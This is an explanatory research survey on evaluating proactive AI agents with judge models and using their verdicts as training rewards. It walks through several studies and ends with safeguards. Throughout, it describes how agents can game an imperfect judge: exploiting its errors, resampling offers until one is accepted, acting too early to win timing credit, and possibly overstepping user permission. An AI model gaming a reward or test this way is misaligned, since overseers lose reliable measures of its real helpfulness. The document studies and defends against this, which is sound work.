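Suppose a team lengthens 100 offers. The judge switches from reject to accept on 18 and from accept to reject on 4, so its acceptance rate rises by 14 points. People switch from reject to accept on 7 and from accept to reject on 5, so their rate rises by 2 points. The judge's rise is 12 points larger, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 23 if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. The judge fails, though the size of the bias is very uncertain. The team should also look at individual offers,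 because the judge's and people's acceptance rates can change by the same amount even when their verdicts switch on different offers.

*RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding out what a reward model responds to, uses a stricter rule. It counts a feature as a possible bias only if the reward model disagrees with people on the original pair and editing the feature in both directions confirms that it affects the score. This avoids treating length as a bias whenever a judge prefers a long answer, but it can miss a bias that hasn't caused a disagreement in the sample.

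Existing pairs of answers take less work to collect than edited ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A judge that favours length does badly on these pairs, but a judge that always picks the shorter answer gets a perfect score. A similar set for proactive offers should therefore include an equal number of pairs in which people preferred the longer offer.

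The swapping test catches judges that only work out whether the user needs help, provided the user needs help at both moments.

Hiding the log from the judge tests for the opposite shortcut, in which it relies only on the wording of the offer. If a judge's accuracy is 90% with the log and chance is 50%, it fails if its accuracy stays above 70% without the log. A judge may behave erratically when part of its usual input is missing, so training a second judge on offers alone is a more reliable test. If the second judge does nearly as well as the first, the labels are predictable from the wording, and the team needs harder examples. This would be a useful check on Lu and colleagues' reward model, which may reject some offers for their vague wording alone. The test has to leave out silences, since an empty proposal has no wording.

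Comparing errors requires human labels but no new offers. A team can divide its offers into short, medium and long and subtract people's acceptance rate from the judge's in each group. Suppose the differences are −8, 0 and +9 points. The judge's overall acceptance rate would nearly match people's, but it would be rejecting good short offers and accepting bad long ones. The same pattern could arise if long offers are harder to judge for some other reason, so the editing test is better evidence that length is the cause.

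If a judge fails, the team can sometimes correct it without retraining. Fein and colleagues work with the vector h that a reward model computes just before its final score. They average the vectors for long answers and for short ones, then scale the difference between the averages to a length of 1 to get a direction p. Replacing h with h − (p·h)p removes the part of h that points along p. This reduced length and hedging biases without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. It worked less well for flattery and for the preference for particular models' styles, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

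Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled worse. This reduced disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%. After any such correction, the team should repeat the tests for every feature, not just the one it corrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that reward models rely on several related features at once, so a model trained against a judge that no longer rewards length may learn to exploit another feature, such as confident tone.

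## Using the judge's verdict as feedback or training reward

A judge that scores finished agents only has to be right about the offers those agents make. If a team also uses the verdicts to improve an agent, the agent's offers change in response. Its score can then rise because it helps more or because it makes more offers that the judge wrongly accepts, and the score alone doesn't show which.

As with agents that make three proposals at once, more attempts give the judge more chances to err. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in 20 unwanted offers. An agent that drafts 16 such offers and sends the first one the judge accepts would send one 56% of the time, if the judge's errors are independent. Reinforcement learning has a similar but more lasting effect, because it makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Wording that the judge wrongly accepted once will turn up more often and at other moments.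 The judge's error rate on a test set of ordinary offers is then a poor estimate of its error rate on this agent's offers.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, whose verdicts would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the language model's score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell. This is known as over-optimisation.

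In one version, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score from the small reward model. The gain in the large model's score roughly followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. A team that has only the small model's score can't tell when it has passed the peak.

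Nobody seems to have traced this curve for a judge of proactiveness, but *PRISM* shows that further training on a score can make a proactive agent worse. After the finished agent was trained again on examples weighted according to a reward-like score, its F1 fell from 86.6% to 80.6%, and the share of its offers that were rejected rose from 23% to 29%, both as judged by a panel of models. *PRISM* attributes the decline to the weights, which depended on unreliable probability estimates. The comparison has only two points, so it can't show whether a little of this training would have helped.

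### Feedback on a draft

Lu and colleagues had the agent draft a proposal, receive feedback from their reward model and then give its final answer. This didn't change the agent's weights, so it also works with a hosted model. The counts below are again reconstructed from published percentages. GPT-4o's counts with feedback give an accuracy of 57.51%, rather than the published 57.61%.

| Agent | Accepted offers | Rejected offers | Correct silences | Missed needs | Accuracy | F1 |
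|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 9 | 2 | 49.78% | 64.60% |
| GPT-4o with feedback | 63 | 51 | 71 | 48 | 57.61% | 56.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 145 | 3 | 0 | 36.12% | 52.15% |
| GPT-4o-mini with feedback | 61 | 35 | 88 | 49 | 63.95% | 59.22% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87 | 141 | 4 | 1 | 39.06% | 55.06% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B with feedback | 74 | 100 | 37 | 22 | 47.64% | 54.81% |

The feedback mostly made the agents stay silent more often. GPT-4o stayed silent at 11 events without it and at 119 with it, and its recall fell from 98.11% to 56.76%. Lu and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B both improved markedly in F1, but LLaMA's F1 fell slightly. They may have meant the setting in which agents could make three proposals, where feedback raised LLaMA's F1 from 69.10% to 74.76% and changed the other two agents' scores by less than 0.3 points.

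Accuracy, which matches the goal Lu and colleagues set for their agent, rose for all three models. Whether the feedback helped GPT-4o therefore depends on whether we count the times it correctly stayed silent.

GPT-4o also seems to have used the feedback badly, ending up with 41 fewer accepted offers than before. Lu and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so GPT-4o's drafts were probably much the same as its original offers. If so, it withdrew or spoiled at least 41 offers that the judge would have accepted. The feedback may have worked as a general warning against interrupting.

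A simple filter that sends every draft the judge accepts and replaces the rest with silence would have avoided this loss. GPT-4o would keep its 104 accepted offers, and its F1 couldn't fall, because a missed need lowers F1 as much as a rejected offer does. If the judge approved of half of the 112 new silences, F1 would rise to 78%.

The filtered agent would also have a precision of 100%, whatever users thought of its offers, because the same judge would filter the offers and then score them by the same test. Lu and colleagues' experiment has a milder form of this problem. The same reward model provided the feedback and the final score, so the higher accuracy shows that the agents moved towards the judge's standard. Without human verdicts on the revised answers, we can't tell whether users would have noticed an improvement.

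The same reward model also seems to have influenced the agents that Lu and colleagues trained, because it played the user in the simulation that produced their training data. After training on this data, LLaMA-3.1-8B had 18 more accepted offers, 35 fewer rejected ones and only 11 more silences. Training therefore seems to have improved the offers themselves, whereas feedback mainly reduced their number, although the same reward model also judged this improvement.

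### Combining rules with a judge's scores

A reward is harder to exploit if the judge is used only for what a program can't check. *PASK* (Xie, Hu et al., 2026) takes this approach for an assistant that follows transcribed conversations. At each turn its model, IntentFlow, stays silent, helps at once or consults its memory of the user before deciding. The model was trained first with supervised learning on about 100,000 synthetic examples, then with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 real-life sessions. The people involved in these sessions, or others who knew the field, had corrected the list of needs.

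The reward has two parts. A set of rules checks whether the output has a valid format and whether the assistant intervened at a suitable time. A language model then scores the help from 1 to 5 on three qualities: alignment with the need on the list, reasonableness in the situation, and necessity, meaning that the help is useful and not redundant. The total is

R = R_rules + w₁ × alignment + w₂ × reasonableness + w₃ × necessity.

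An advantage of this design is that an agent can't improve its timing score with better wording. But the reward could still favour speaking. If the judge's scores are added only when the agent offers help, even a useless offer earns the minimum of 1 on each quality, while silence adds nothing. If the weights add up to 1, the timing rule would have to penalise a needless offer by more than one point to make silence the better choice. A team copying this design could start the scale at −2 instead of 1, so that poor offers lose points.

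IntentFlow doesn't seem to have learned to offer help indiscriminately. On a test of 3,936 turns, it correctly handled 83.1% of the turns with a need, up from 28.8% for the model it started from, while its accuracy on turns without a need fell only from 88.9% to 85.2%. These figures combine the effects of both training stages, and GPT-5.2 judged the offers, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

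Xie and colleagues also had 20 people per type of situation rate the whole system. Most ratings were around 3 or 4. Learning was rated highest and daily life lowest, with some daily life scores near 1 or 2. These ratings are useful evidence about the product, but without ratings from before the reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether that stage improved it.

### Rewarding good timing

In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that listens to conversations between professionals and clients and prepares actions in the professional's software. In a call about a home loan, for example, the agent has to choose an action, fill in its details and decide when it is ready. Their references cover a range of turns because there is often more than one good moment for an action. A language model that can read the whole conversation, including what comes later, marks the turns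 at which each action would be suitable.

For each turn, the agent produces several candidate sets of actions. The training method, GRPO, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more likely. Ding and colleagues compared rewards calculated from the references with rewards from a prompted judge that had a written standard for proactive behaviour. They also combined the two in the form

R = (1 − λ) × R_reference + λ × R_judge,

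where λ rose from 0 to 0.3 during training. The table shows how results on the home-loan conversations changed from before the reinforcement learning.

| Change in | Judge only | References plus judge | References only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed early enough | +252% | +44% | −25% |
| Actions marked as ready | +485% | +43% | −54% |
| False triggers | +520% | −17% | −75% |
| Match with reference actions | −38% | +51% | +85% |

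Training with the judge alone raised the share of actions the agent marked as ready from about 8% to 47%. False triggers grew by a similar factor, so the agent may have acted more often without choosing much worse each time, but the client would still see more mistakes. With references alone, the agent matched them better but became more hesitant. Training with both improved on the untrained agent on all four measures, but this depended on how the reward was designed. A version that rewarded only the best-matching action in each set, with the same weight on the judge, raised false triggers by 153%.

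Ding and colleagues also varied the maximum λ from 0 to 1, with five training runs at each setting. The more weight the judge had, the faster ready actions and false triggers increased, and the more slowly the match with the references improved. This is good evidence that rewarding the agent with the judge's verdicts made it act more often. Other causes are possible, though, because on a second data set, from customer support, false triggers rose under every reward tested, including those without a judge.

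The timing measure also has a weakness, which is that it sets no limit on how early an action can come. An action counts as early enough if it comes no later than some turn in the reference range. If a loan application becomes suitable at turn 20, proposing it at turn 2 gets full marks. An agent can therefore improve its score without any sense of timing, so the score means little unless false triggers are reported with it.

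To check that the result didn't depend on one judge, Ding and colleagues trained agents on 100 conversations, using GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The agents' timing scores ranged from 0.169 to 0.190, and their matches with the references from 0.400 to 0.429, so the choice among these judges made little difference to the agents' behaviour. All three judges could still be biased toward early action. Comparison with the references can't rule this out, because a language model wrote them. Ding and colleagues propose having people mark the earliest suitable moment for each action, which would be a better standard.

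### A trained agent that people checked

In *"Excuse me, may I say something..." CoLabScience, A Proactive AI Assistant* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people rated the trained agent's interventions directly. The agent follows simulated meetings of biomedical researchers. A small model decides when to speak and a larger one writes the contribution. The small model's reward is 1 when its decision matches the label for that moment and 0 otherwise, so there is no judge's opinion for the model to exploit.

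Two master's students with biomedical backgrounds rated 100 pairs of interventions from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced each one. The trained agent scored 4.65 for timing, against 4.36 for a pair of GPT models prompted with examples. It also scored higher for quality (4.35 against 4.18) and helpfulness (4.60 against 4.43).

This is the kind of check that *PASK* and *ProActor* need, but it has two gaps. The students compared the trained agent with other models, not with the same agent before training, so they didn't measure the effect of training. They also rated only interventions, so they couldn't mark the agent down for staying silent when it should have spoken. On labelled test data, the agent caught 61.7% of the moments that called for an intervention. A team should show raters the same agent before and after training, and have them rate its silences as well as its interventions.

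### A threshold that depends on costs

*PRISM* keeps the decision to speak outside the reward. Its agent estimates the probability that the user needs help (p_need) and the probability that she would accept the offer (p_accept). A fixed rule then compares p_accept with a threshold. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, an offer that the user rejects, and C_FN is the cost of a missed need.

If the agent speaks, its expected cost is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. If it stays silent, its expected cost is p_accept × p_need × C_FN, because silence only does harm if she needs help and would have accepted it. Speaking is at least as good when

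p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN).

Suppose the penalty for a missed need is twice that for a false alarm (C_FA = 1, C_FN = 2), and there is a 0.5 probability that the programmer would accept an offer to summarise her OAuth results. If p_need is 0.8, the threshold is 1 / 2.6 = 0.38, so the agent speaks. The expected penalty is 0.5 for speaking and 0.8 for staying silent. If p_need is 0.2, the threshold is 1 / 1.4 = 0.71, so the agent stays silent.

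A product team can change the penalties for false alarms and missed needs without retraining the agent. In *PRISM*, raising the false-alarm penalty from a quarter of the missed-need penalty to 1.2 times that penalty increased precision from 70.4% to 76.8% and reduced recall from 100% to 89.6%. A team could also set a higher false-alarm penalty for a user who hates interruptions.

The rule makes two debatable assumptions. It treats need and acceptance as independent, although people who need help are presumably more likely to accept it. If the programmer would accept the offer exactly when she needs it, and both probabilities are 0.5, the chance of a harmful silence is 0.5, not the 0.25 in the formula. A model following the rule would then stay silent too often. The rule also assumes that an accepted offer does no harm, even if the programmer didn't need it and lost her train of thought reading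 it.

### The test that a fixed threshold won

The rule also requires the agent's probability estimates to be calibrated. For example, users should need help in about 70% of the cases where the agent estimates 70%. *PRISM* tried three thresholds on Qwen3-8B before training it for the task.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 92.42% | 71.96% | 80.74% |
| Based on costs alone | 38.54% | 59.67% | 46.83% |
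| Based on costs and need | 72.41% | 68.29% | 70.29% |

The fixed threshold clearly performed better. The researchers attribute this to poor calibration, which is plausible, since a threshold calculated from a bad estimate of need will also be bad. Even their trained agent's estimates of need were off by an average of 21.5 percentage points, or 12.2 after a correction.

But the results don't fit the formula. If the threshold based on costs alone is the same formula with p_need set to 1, it can never be higher than the threshold that also uses need. The agent should therefore speak at least as often with the cost-only threshold, and its recall should be at least as high, but in the test its recall was far lower.

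The explanation may be in an appendix, which gives the code's default threshold as p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN). This threshold rises as need increases, so in the programmer's case the agent would stay silent when she probably needs help (a threshold of 0.62) and speak when she probably doesn't (0.29). The order of the recall figures fits this reversed rule, but the results for different costs fit the correct one, so different experiments may have used different versions. Until someone repeats the test with the correct formula, the existing result is weak evidence against cost-based thresholds and weak evidence that calibration was the problem.

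*PRISM* also uses verdicts to choose training examples. A larger model answers each example, and the researchers keep the answers with the highest values of

y_accept − (q_need − y_need)² − (q_accept − y_accept)²,

where q is the larger model's estimate, y is the label (0 or 1), and the last term applies only if the model predicted a need. An accepted offer with good estimates scores close to 1. A correct silence has no acceptance to count, so it can score at most 0. Keeping the highest values therefore favours examples of speaking, which may be why the faster version of *PRISM*'s agent almost never stayed silent. Ranking offers and silences separately would avoid this.

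The benefit of this selection is also uncertain. *PRISM* reports an F1 of 76.09% for training without it and 86.61% with it. But the published recall of 100% and precision of 72.43% for the agent trained without it imply an F1 of 84.0%. If those two figures are right, the selection added 2.6 points, not 10.5.

### What acceptance leaves out

The harm from interruptions adds up, but a judge that sees one moment at a time can't measure the total. Suppose each accepted offer is worth 1 to the programmer, but the first interruption in an hour does 0.2 of harm, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and so on. Five accepted offers leave her better off by 2, while ten leave her worse off by 1, yet a reward for acceptances would favour the ten. Xie and colleagues include this kind of harm when they define the agent's goal as maximising the total of R_help − λ × C_intr over time, where C_intr is the harm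 from intruding. The closest thing to C_intr in their actual reward is the judge's score for necessity, which still covers only one offer.

The harm from missing a need or interrupting the user also varies with the situation. *PRISM* assumes that it stays constant, but acknowledges that a missed need matters more near a deadline and that an interruption does less harm when the user is visibly stuck.

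Acceptance doesn't show whether help taught the user something or left her needing more help. In a small test of Xie and colleagues' assistant, quiz scores after a five-minute learning task were about 6 without it and 7 to 7.5 with it. Each group had only five people, so this is weak evidence that the assistant helps people learn. To test for dependence, researchers would have to take the assistant away and see how people manage a week later.

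Under Lu and colleagues' R, an agent loses nothing when a user learns to do the task herself, because correctly staying silent earns as much as making an offer the user accepts. If a team used F1 as the reward instead, correct silences would earn nothing, so the agent would score higher with users who kept needing its help.

Users may also accept an offer without authorising everything the agent then does. The programmer might accept "fix the payment page" and expect to see the changes before they go live. A judge that reads only the offer can't tell whether the agent later did more than the user allowed. There seems to be no published study of whether rewarding initiative makes agents more likely to exceed their permission. Ding and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for explicit consent before anything irreversible, such as submitting a loan application. Their agent already labels each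 action as pending, ready or triggered, so a program can hold every ready action until a person confirms it.

### Safeguards during training

The most important safeguard is to collect fresh human labels on the agent's offers during training. Labels from before training cover only the old agent's offers, and the new agent's offers may benefit from mistakes in the judge that the old ones never exposed. A team could save the agent at several points and have people label 200 of its offers each time. With three ratings per offer, at the $1.30 per rating that Harfi and colleagues paid, each round would cost $780. If the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising while people's falls, the team should go back to an earlier version of the agent.

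Even a sample of 200 offers gives only a rough estimate of how often people accept them. A drop in acceptance from 60% to 50% between two rounds would be only just distinguishable from chance, so a team shouldn't react to a change of two or three points. The team also needs labels for the cases where the model stayed silent. GPT-4o's precision rose when it received feedback, but a team that checked only its offers would have missed the 48 needs it left unmet.

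The team can add the new labels to the judge's training data, which corrects the mistakes that the agent has learned to exploit. In that case, it has to hold out some of the new labels for testing and repeat the checks for surface features on the new judge.

The final test should use a judge that wasn't used to train the agent or choose which version to keep. If the agent's score rises by 15 points with the training judge but only 3 with the other, most of the improvement is probably specific to the training judge. Lu and colleagues' released reward model could be the second judge for an agent trained with prompted models as judges. But different judges can make the same mistakes, as *PRISM*'s panels did, so people still need to check a gain that appears with both.

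A cap on offers limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. If a separate program allows at most three offers an hour, the agent can't get around the cap with better wording. The cap should also apply during training. An agent that learned to speak at every chance would use up its three offers in the first few minutes and have none left when the programmer got stuck. If it trains under the cap, with a reward that covers the whole hour, it can learn to save an offer for when she needs it.
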